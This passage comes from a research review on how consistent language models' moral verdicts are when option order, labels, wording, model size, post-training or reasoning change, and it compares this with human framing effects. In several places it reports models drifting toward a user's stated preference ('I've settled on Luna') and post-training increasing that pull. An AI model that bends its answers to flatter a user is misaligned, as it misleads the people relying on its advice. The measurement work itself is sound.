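Zhou and colleagues combined the three results into one score using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula behind Scherrer and colleagues' consistency measure. Here it measures how far apart two consistency rates are. Their measure of position bias is the sum of the letter-swap result's divergences from the other two results. Their measure of letter bias, which they call selection bias, is the same sum for the whole-line result. They adjusted each of the three consistency rates by a small multiple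 of these measures, then averaged the adjusted rates.

This correction doesn't work well. The divergence has no direction, so a model that always answers B also gets a very high score for position bias, because its letter-swap and whole-line results are far apart. The adjustment also raises the letter-swap result when position bias is high, even though position bias has already inflated that result.

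The correction makes little difference. The corrected averages are 60.7% for ambiguous scenarios and 84.8% for clear ones, compared with simple averages of about 62% and 85% for the uncorrected results. So the main finding, that models are more consistent when one option is clearly better, doesn't depend on the correction.

### Moral preferences that came from the layout

Order and label effects can also make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg found this when they repeated a study by Takemoto, which used Moral Machine scenarios to compare several models' preferences with people's. In each scenario, the model had to choose between two outcomes of a self-driving car's brake failure, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2".

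Researchers reproduced the published results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost exactly, using 50,000 scenarios. When they changed the option labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. It either gave no valid answer or almost always chose (B).

A model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences in a balanced test, but the program that generated these scenarios had not balanced which outcome got which label. By Oh and Demberg's count, Case 1 spared more people in about 75% of the scenarios that varied group size, and spared pets in about 75% of those that varied species. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more people and to prefer pets to humans. For two other factors, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and whether the car swerved, each side always had the same label.

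Oh and Demberg then generated balanced scenarios. Two versions of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of them, and showed almost no preference on many of the factors. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had clearer preferences, but many of these differed from those in the original study.

Next they tested four open models for robustness. The table shows how often each model's answer differed from its answer to the original prompt. For the last row, they changed only the formatting, using two vertical bars to separate the sections of the prompt.

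| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" swapped, text in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Text swapped, labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Vertical bars added | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and did not report a noise floor. The last row is a rough substitute, because the bars should hardly affect the verdicts. It suggests that about half of Llama 3.1 70B's changes after the text swap may be noise, but Mistral's 78% is a very large order effect. Oh and Demberg attribute it to a preference for a label, but a preference for one position in the list fits better. A model that always chose the same label would have changed its verdict under both swaps, and Mistral changed its verdict in only 10% of cases when the labels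 moved.

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three models did so in 1.3% or fewer. These figures look worse than those for individual changes to the prompt because a single different answer among the 16 counts as a failure. They still support Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the earlier results about these models' moral preferences were unreliable.

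### Order in 640 trolley problems

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested far more models. They wrote 640 short dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, with one to five people on each side. The models answered each dilemma several times, usually at temperature 1.

The consistency score is the share of answer pairs, one from each order, in which the model saved the same group. A model that always answers A scores 0, one that always saves the same group scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.5 on average. A score below 1 can therefore reflect position effects, indecision or both.

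The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was the most consistent of the 57 models ranked by this score, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was the least. Larger models ranked higher in the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Gemini 1.5 families. But GPT-4.1 nano came second overall and GPT-4.1 mini fourth, while the full GPT-4.1 was in the middle. The smaller Gemma 2 also ranked above the larger one, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 was the least consistent of the five Qwen 1.5 models.

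Models that saved the larger group more often tended to be more consistent (r = 0.64). Samway and colleagues point out that this correlation is partly automatic, because a model can't save the larger group every time if its choice depends on the order.

### Rankings that change with the order

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They examined whether each model's choices fit any ranking of moral values, which requires the choices to be transitive, meaning they contain no cycles.

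Wasson and colleagues had models compare one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. They used six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented each of the 21 possible pairs of principles in both orders. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly instead of sampling, so any sizeable difference between the two orders comes from the order itself.

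Five models, six sets and two orders gave 60 groups of 21 choices. The model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking in 36 groups. The model followed that ranking with at least 90% probability on all 21 choices in only 8 groups, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues then compared the two orders and found that reversing the order changed either the ranking or which choices broke transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. The reversal had no effect on GPT-5.2 in three of its six sets or on DeepSeek in one, but it affected the other three models in every set.

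The models could have kept most of their individual verdicts and still done badly on this test, because a single reversed pair usually changes the result. If each pair had an independent 9% chance of reversing, about 86% of sets would contain at least one reversal, which is close to the reported 26 out of 30.

Some changes were much larger. In one set, Grok ranked a woman who deliberately runs over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongdoers, but ranked her sixth when the order was reversed. A morgue employee who eats pizza off a dead body fell from second place to last, below a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rivals.

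Near-complete reversals like this show why testing transitivity in one order isn't enough. Suppose a researcher keeps the seven descriptions in a fixed sequence and always puts the earlier one first in each pair. A model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and the opposite ranking if the researcher reverses each pair.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets, and Wasson and colleagues call it an artifact of aggregation. This is a good reason not to assume that a model applies its averaged ranking in any particular case. It is a weaker objection to averaging the two orders of one question,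 because the study also averaged over different descriptions, and a model may reasonably rate some violations of loyalty as worse than others.

### Confusion or near-indifference

A reversal may mean that the model lost track of the options, or that it barely preferred either one and their position decided the answer. Wasson and colleagues consider any reversal undesirable, but one caused by a near-tie would reveal much less about how well a model understands moral questions than one caused by losing track of the options.

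If position only breaks ties, swapping the options should stop reversing the verdict as one option becomes clearly better. If the model is confused, swapping them should reverse easy verdicts too. GPT-4o followed the first pattern when Mazeika and colleagues had it choose between a car and various sums of money.

Oh and Demberg's data allow a direct comparison. For each of six factors, they selected about 1,000 scenarios in which the two groups differed only in that factor. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Here a case counts as a reversal if the model doesn't give the same answer to all three prompts: the original, the changed version with "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the changed version with "(A)" and "(B)". Random answers would produce a reversal 75% of the time.

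| The groups differ in | Text swapped | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Species (humans or pets) | 4% | 54% |
| Number of people | 16% | 73% |
| Social status | 39% | 77% |
| Age | 73% | 80% |
| Gender | 76% | 89% |
| Fitness | 78% | 80% |

The middle column looks like near-indifference. The model almost always saved humans over pets, whichever option came first, but its answers varied about as much as random ones when the groups differed only in gender or fitness. Oh and Demberg take the low overall consistency as a sign that models can't reason about moral dilemmas. But many people would say that gender and fitness shouldn't decide who lives, and a model that followed that principle would have no reason to prefer either group.

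The reversals in the right-hand column look more like confusion, since they are common even when the choice is between humans and pets. In a separate test with an obvious answer, whether to kill or spare a group of people, the same model was right 98% of the time with the usual "(A)" and "(B)" labels but only 79% when the list began with "(B)". Oh and Demberg suggest that models rarely see such lists in training.

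One answer reproduced by Samway and colleagues also offers some evidence that models break ties by position. Asked to choose between two criminals and two women, the model finds no moral reason to prefer either group, calls the decision essentially random, and picks the group that comes first. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to its consistency. Zhou and colleagues compared the average probability that ten open models gave to their chosen answers with how consistent the models were, and found almost no relationship (R² below 0.01). This is compatible with near-indifference, because a nearly indifferent model can still give an answer a high probability if it is drawn to that answer's letter or position. Gemma 2B was highly confident even on ambiguous scenarios, where swapping the options' text reversed most of its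 verdicts.

Comparing the probabilities in both orders is better, but a model that picks the first option 95% of the time in either order could still be indifferent between the two and strongly tend to break ties in favor of the first. A researcher can test this by improving one option step by step until the model chooses it in both orders. If a small improvement is enough, the options were nearly tied, but if it takes a large one, position can override a real preference.

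The newer models' verdicts probably don't change only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. In Wasson and colleagues' test, people rated the description of the morgue employee 3.2 out of 5 for wrongness and that of the bake sale 1.9, yet Grok's verdict on the pair depended on their order. Grok may not share those ratings, but it is hard to see the two as almost equally wrong.

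Choosing by position can cause harm even when the options are truly tied. If a clinic always lists patients alphabetically, a model that breaks ties in favour of the first patient listed will keep favouring people whose names come early in the alphabet, which a coin toss would not do.

### Newer and larger models

Order effects seem to be smaller in the better recent models, but size alone doesn't predict them well. Zhou and colleagues found Llama 2 70B less consistent than Llama 2 7B, but Llama 3 70B more consistent than Llama 3 8B. Samway and colleagues' ranking doesn't consistently follow model size either. Training can also change a model's sensitivity to order, and in *Consistency Is Not Validity* it halved the flip rate.

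Recent results depend partly on how strict the test is. Most models in *ABHBench* showed no significant order effect in any scenario, whereas most of Wasson and colleagues' rankings changed. One reversed choice in 21 can change a ranking, but may not be enough to produce a significant effect when scenarios are tested individually.

The five models that Wasson and colleagues tested are among the newest with results for swapped moral options. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five, but reversing the order still changed its results in half of the sets. Wasson and colleagues queried the models between January and April 2026, with reasoning turned off, and had to leave out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide the probabilities they needed. Huang tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, but measured position mainly as one component of yes-no bias.

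## Whether size, training or longer reasoning makes verdicts steadier

When developers release a more capable model, they usually change several things at once. The new model may have more parameters, more recent training data, a different post-training recipe and a reasoning mode. If its verdicts are steadier than its predecessor's, any of these could be the reason. Reasoning is the easiest to test separately, because users can switch it on and off in some models. Newer training data is the hardest, because developers rarely change only the data.

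### Size

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* found that larger models were somewhat less sensitive to negation and framing. Parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the variation in sensitivity among the 16 models (r² = 0.25, p = 0.05). But most of the commercial developers don't publish parameter counts, so many of the sizes must be estimates. The smallest models also ran in quantized form, which stores each parameter less precisely and can make answers worse. Quantization may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of size. Size didn't predict sensitivity well among the GPT models, where GPT-5-mini scored 0.33 on the sensitivity index, between GPT-5.1 (0.18) and GPT-5.2 (0.37).

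A clean test of size would compare models from one family, trained at several sizes with the same data and post-training. The researcher would run every size at the same numerical precision, with reasoning off, and measure a noise floor for each. The test should also use dilemmas on which all the sizes have about equally strong preferences, since otherwise a larger model might flip less often only because its preferences are stronger. The within-family comparisons by Delaflor and colleagues and by Samway and colleagues meet only some of these conditions.

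*Consistency Is Not Validity* comes fairly close to testing whether size makes moral verdicts steadier, though it compares only two sizes and the task wasn't giving moral verdicts. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked two Gemma 4 models, which they call 4B and 31B, to pick the better of two human-written arguments. Each model judged 15,000 pairs in both orders. The table shows how often each model's choice changed with the order.

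| How clearly people preferred one argument | Gemma 4B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Very clearly | 22.7% | 2.6% |

The larger model rarely reversed its choice when one argument was clearly better, as we would expect if order mattered only in close cases. The smaller model still reversed more than a fifth of these easy choices, which suggests that it had trouble with the task itself. When they picked the same argument in both orders, the two models agreed with people about equally often (78.5% and 80.4%). But the larger model chose consistently on many more pairs, so these percentages cover different sets of arguments. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and didn't report how often each model changed its choice when the order stayed the same, so some of the smaller model's reversals may be random variation.

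### Newer releases

Researchers usually use release date as a proxy for newer training data, but it also reflects every other change a developer has made. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked 22 models about 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas. Most developers' newer models chose the rule-breaking action less often than their older ones, typically in under 25% of answers. The models in the original 2023 survey were much closer to an even split.

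These rates average over six question forms, so a very low rate also means the forms agree. If a model breaks the rule in 5% of answers overall, it can't break it in more than 30% of answers under any one form. A rate of 25% doesn't show the same agreement, because a model could break the rule every time under one form and 10% of the time under the other five.

Parikh's study of everyday choices offers the most detailed evidence of a change across model generations. The first version covered 45 models, and the October 2026 revision covers 106. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with "Luna is the better choice, right?" 4 points more often than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with it 28 points less often. This difference, called the tag effect, went from +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

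A model whose answer didn't depend on the tag would score zero, so on this test GPT-3.5 Turbo was steadier than its successor. The newer models no longer agree just because the user wants them to, which may sound like progress, but they were still open to other kinds of pressure. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of 106 models. Ending the request with "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of them.

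The strength of the trend also depends on how the neutral question is worded. Within model families, the rank correlation between release order and the tag effect was −0.50 for the wording above, −0.32 when the question named both options, and only −0.11, which could easily be chance, for "Should I go with Luna?" The models said yes to these neutral questions 48%, 31% and 71% of the time. Agreement with the "right?" version rose by only about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the neutral rate, so a neutral question that draws more agreement makes the tag effect look more negative.

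Parikh does not attribute the change to any one cause, because newer models are usually more capable and the later ones also had a higher limit on output length. A "no" could also mean the model refused to choose between two matters of taste.

### Post-training

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from different stages of post-training, so researchers can see what changed after each stage. Parikh gave the same everyday decisions to checkpoints from four such models: Tulu 3, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and two sizes of OLMo 3.

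All four finished models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 10 to 28 points, while none of the base models detectably did. In the larger OLMo, the effect of saying "I've settled on it" was +19 points both in the base model and after training on example conversations. It rose to +42 points after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

The larger OLMo already responded to the user's stated choice before post-training, so its base model wasn't just answering at random. These checkpoints are therefore good evidence that post-training can make a model more sensitive to wording. The evidence is imperfect because Parikh had to present the questions to the base models in a different format, and one base model gave a yes or no only about half the time.

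Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 models suggests the same for moral dilemmas. Moore and colleagues also found that chat models were mostly less consistent than their base models. Chat training did, however, make Llama 3 more consistent across paraphrases of a question, while making it about 60% more inconsistent across related questions on a topic.

There is also evidence that training can make verdicts steadier. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, training halved how often the 4B Gemma changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas when the order of the options was swapped. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model argue each one from five ethical theories, writing eight answers each time. The model then compared its answers in pairs and received a higher reward for those it judged better argued.

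This reward did not depend on whether the model gave the same verdict in both orders, so the steadier verdicts were probably a by-product. The training mainly taught the model to commit to an answer. It used "must" and "should" more often, and the share of indirect replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The improvements from training also didn't carry over to a neighbouring task. When the trained model judged the human-written arguments again, its choice depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, gave an even lower flip rate on the dilemmas, 2.1%. The original model could evidently give the same verdict in both orders, but it needed examples to do so.

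#### How decisiveness can help and hurt

Post-training can make some verdicts steadier and others less steady even if its only effect is to make the model more decisive. Suppose, in Huang's logistic model, that the format pulls a language model toward one answer with a susceptibility of m = 0.2. Training doesn't change this pull, but it narrows the zone in which the language model wavers from s = 0.5 to s = 0.05. The table gives the chance that one answer to a question and one answer to its reverse imply different verdicts.

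| The model's stance | Before (s = 0.5) | After (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference (θ = 0.5) | 41% | under 1% |
| Slight preference (θ = 0.1) | 51% | 88% |

Before training, most of the disagreement comes from indecision. Afterwards, the model is almost perfectly consistent when it has a clear preference, but when its preference is slight, the format decides the verdict nearly every time. A researcher could therefore conclude that training had fixed the problem or caused it, depending on whether the test used mostly easy cases or close calls.

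Lowering the temperature also makes answers more decisive without changing what a model has learned. When Elkins and Chun set the temperature to 0 for seven of their models, sensitivity to framing rose by 0.13. They calculated this figure with an older version of their measure and rely only on the direction of the change, but a rise is what we would expect from the table if many of the dilemmas were close calls.

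### Reasoning before answering

In April 2026, Madur compared instant and thinking modes in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases, and in both modes every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Claude and DeepSeek went from ten matching pairs in instant mode to nine in thinking mode, and the other models' counts didn't change.

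These results leave very little room for improvement, and each decline comes from a single pair. With only ten pairs, the confidence intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. The experiment suggests that these models handle ordinary paraphrases well, but it provides almost no evidence about whether thinking helps.

Thinking changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Some of these changes may be noise, because a model's three answers in the same mode disagreed on up to 7% of scenarios. The models also differed greatly in how much thinking they did, with Claude averaging 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen 2,639. Gemini had no setting that turned thinking off completely, so its "instant" mode used minimal thinking.

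Madur tested models with and without thinking on ten dilemmas, each in three versions with different details, such as people's age, religion or nationality. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three dilemmas without thinking and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one, and Claude and Gemini stayed at one. This hints at a benefit, but the counts are too small to prove much.

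The other hint is that agreement between models rose with thinking on the 21 scenarios where the five models had disagreed in instant mode, from an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs to 6.7. But Madur picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so almost any change in the verdicts would tend to increase agreement. Similarly, agreement could not rise on the other 79 scenarios, where all five models had already agreed, and it fell on four of them.

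#### Retesting the utilitarian claim

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. They used one wording for each of two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

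Himmelreich (2026) tried four wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* The original wording named the dilemma without describing it and asked, for example, "Should I pull the lever?" One variant changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", another described the case in full, and a third asked whether the action was morally permissible. Each model answered every wording 100 times. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of "yes", the utilitarian answer, across the four wordings.

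| Model | Reasons first? | Trolley | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14–100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 88–100% | 0–92% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100% | 2–71% |
| o3 | Yes | 86–97% | 5–43% |

On the trolley problem, the difference that Pfeffer and colleagues had found disappeared. With the original wording, GPT-4o answered yes only 14% of the time, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. With the full description, it answered yes every time. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the models' answers to this dilemma more robust, but not more utilitarian.

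On the footbridge dilemma, however, GPT-4o was perfectly steady and the reasoning models were not. Refusals explain only part of this, because the share of yes among the reasoning models' clear answers also rose. With the original wording, o3-mini said yes in 2% of its answers and no in 12%, so about 14% of its clear answers were yes. With the full description, that share was at least 71%. For o3, it rose from 11% to at least 61%.

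Steadiness in this table isn't always a good sign. GPT-4o-mini looks fairly robust on the trolley problem, but in an extra test it kept saying "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". A change in verdict isn't always a contradiction either, since someone can think an action is permissible without thinking that one should do it. GPT-4o-mini said yes to the footbridge question 92% of the time when it was about permissibility, and at most 7% of the time otherwise.

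The study compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as Madur's does. It also shows that comparing results from different days can be misleading. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the prompt and model version were the same.

#### Where reasoning helped

Some of the largest improvements came in tests where the main difficulty was the form of the question or answer. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 on Elkins and Chun's index of sensitivity to negation and framing, and the reasoning version scored 0.20. Only the reasoning version could work out what disagreeing with "he should not rob the shop" would mean before answering. The index is based on only 14 dilemmas, so the confidence intervals overlap (0.25 to 0.71 and 0.06 to 0.40).

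Huang also found that reasoning moved the overall yes-no bias much closer to zero in some models, by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced only part of the bias. It nearly eliminated the position effect, from −0.13 to −0.02, but had no clear effect on the pull toward the word "no". GPT-5.4-mini's overall bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 with some reasoning, then fell to +0.11 with the most.

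A single measure can miss an improvement. As Huang requested more reasoning from GPT-5.6-Luna, the model's overall bias stayed at about −0.08, but its preference for affirmative answers when it answered with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

A model may also not reason when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Luna used none on 60.5%. Even with a budget of about 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. Studies that find little or no effect from enabling reasoning, such as Sauter and Schirmer's, may therefore be comparing two sets of answers that the model gave without much reasoning.

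#### Where reasoning did not settle the verdict

van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four reasoning models the same everyday conflicts under different task instructions, and the models changed 19.4% of their verdicts. For standard models, the corresponding figures were about 22% to 28%, depending on which two sets of instructions they compared. This is at best a modest improvement, and the two groups contained different models.

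They also looked for signs in the written reasoning that a model was checking itself, such as reconsidering a first impression. When a model checked itself under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed across them only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. The harder conflicts probably caused both the checking and the disagreement, because when one model checked itself on a conflict, the others did so on the same conflict 85.2% of the time. However, QwQ-32B checked itself often and was the least stable of the four models, and its reasoning tended to go back and forth between verdicts without settling on a reason for either.

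In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B work through 1,200 scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. The leading theory changed from one step to the next in 55.4% to 57.7% of cases, depending on the model, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout.

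The changes in the leading theory are less chaotic than they sound, because its lead was usually narrow. It averaged less than 30 points at every step, when an even split would give each theory 20, so a small shift in emphasis could change the leader. The instructions also encouraged changes, because the third step was to consider several perspectives. The prompt set these steps, and the models' own reasoning modes may work differently.

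Answers that switched between moral theories more often were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion (p = 0.015), which suggests some connection between switching and unstable verdicts. But in a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, step-by-step answers matched the benchmark's labels less often when the models had to use only one theory (53.4%) than when they could draw on any theory (60.8%).

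#### Why these results are compatible

Reasoning can help a model understand what an answer means without helping it decide what is right. If someone asks whether the model opposes having a friend kill the injured deer, a model that favours killing it can work out in a few sentences of reasoning that it should say no. That would explain Grok's improvement and much of Huang's evidence. But understanding the word "oppose" doesn't determine how much the deer's suffering should count against a reluctance to order a death.

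On a close call like that, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to reach a different verdict. It may focus on the animal's pain in one run and on the friend who has to do the killing in another, and the wording can affect which comes up first. The footbridge results and the everyday conflicts fit this pattern, while Madur's paraphrases were so easy for the models that reasoning had almost nothing to correct.

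The same distinction may explain some of the effect of size. The larger Gemma made far fewer order-dependent choices than the smaller one when people clearly preferred one argument, but it still reversed about one in six choices when people hardly preferred either. Greater capability, whether from more parameters or more reasoning, seems to help most when the model already has a clear preference and only has to express it correctly.

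## Whether models are steadier than people

People also change their verdicts when someone describes a hard choice differently, and psychologists measured this long before anyone tested language models. A model that changes its verdict on a fifth of dilemmas might still be steadier than the person asking it for advice. That depends on how often people change theirs under the same kind of reframing.

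### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programs described by how many people they would save. A second group chose between the same programs, described by how many people would die.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
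|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Die | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

The outcomes are the same in both rows, since saving 200 of the 600 means the other 400 die. Yet most people preferred the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

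Trolley cases show a similar but less consistent pattern. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people were more likely to agree to divert a runaway trolley when the question was worded in terms of saving the five people on the main track than when it was worded in terms of killing the one on the side track. The order of the dilemmas also affected answers in a series made up of a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that such effects are not always large and do not always appear.

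McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Valence framing means describing the same options by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or their bad outcomes, such as lives lost. In experiments that compared two groups, the groups differed by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, that is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% choosing one of them. The original disease result is about 1.4 on the same scale, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect size.

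Even 0.50 is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, perhaps because journals are less likely to publish them. When McDonald and colleagues added estimates of the missing results, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%. This correction assumes the results would be symmetrical if none were missing, so the lower figure is also uncertain.

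The experiments also cover a narrow range of moral questions. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. The average effect across all scenarios other than the original was somewhat smaller (0.46, compared with 0.55 for the original).

Framing effects have held up better than some other supposed influences on moral judgment. As The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out, priming research once seemed to show that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change people's moral judgments, but those effects now appear not to be real.

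### Philosophers and the same puzzles

In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order of familiar moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers as much as it affected other people. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would shrink the effect, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields.

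Each participant judged Switch, a version of the trolley problem with a runaway boxcar, and one other trolley-type case. The second case was either Push, which resembles the footbridge dilemma, or Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table gives the average ratings for philosophers and non-philosophers together.

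| Case | Rating when seen first | Rating when seen second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people rated flipping the switch as mildly good if they saw that case first, but as slightly bad if they had just considered killing someone more directly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that this order effect was weaker among philosophers, although their sample was large enough to detect even a small difference.

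Participants also answered the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, one with each wording. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when they mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the puzzles, claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equally good or bad when Switch came first,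 and 56% did so when it came second. That comparison included only 99 specialists, though, and the subgroup tests could have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the cases came in one order and 46% when they came in the other. The 2015 study found almost no difference (59% and 62%).

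### Whether such effects make moral intuitions unreliable

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who co-wrote the meta-analysis, argues that because we know about framing effects, we should not trust our moral intuitions without independent support. Moral intuitions are moral judgments that people make without inferring them from other beliefs. If someone approves of an action under one wording and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgments is wrong, and a way of forming judgments that produces such errors often enough is unreliable.

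Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but denies that the experiments show intuitions to be unreliable enough to need it. In one study she reviews, people judged a man who lied to sell a defective car. Of those who first read about him lying to a stranger, 88% thought that lying to a friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. She infers that reversing the order would have changed the answers of 22% of people, but not of the other 78%.

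She applies this method to a range of studies and finds that people would have kept their verdict about 80% of the time. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable chance of error is 45%, so she thinks 80% may be reliable enough. She also expects smaller effects on everyday moral questions, where people have firmer opinions than about runaway trolleys. That would fit the evidence on models, which usually change their verdicts less often when one option is clearly better.

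Her average depends partly on what she counts as a moral judgment. She excludes the original disease problem, which McDonald and colleagues include, because it asks people which program they favour, not which is morally right. Only half of the verdicts on that problem would have stayed the same by her method.

McDonald and colleagues object, more basically, that the difference between two groups does not measure the chance that a particular person's verdict depends on the wording. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an action under one wording and 40% of another group approve under a second. These results would fit if 20% of people approved only under the first wording and everyone else gave the same answer to both. They would also fit if everyone changed their verdict, with 60% approving only under the first wording and 40% only under the second. For the disease problem, the share of people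 who would change could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. The 80% figure is therefore the largest share of steady verdicts that the results allow.

On the other hand, for people as for models, the guaranteed error rate is only half the share of verdicts that depend on the wording. Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be, as McDonald and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier article, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues replied to the philosopher Joshua May, who had argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments and only in small ways. They disputed his estimates and argued that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if those estimates were right.

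#### Asking the same people twice

Researchers have to give both versions of a question to the same people to find out how many of them change their verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) make this argument in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and test four types of moral framing this way. Like studies of models, such studies need a noise floor, which is the rate at which verdicts change when the question is repeated unchanged.

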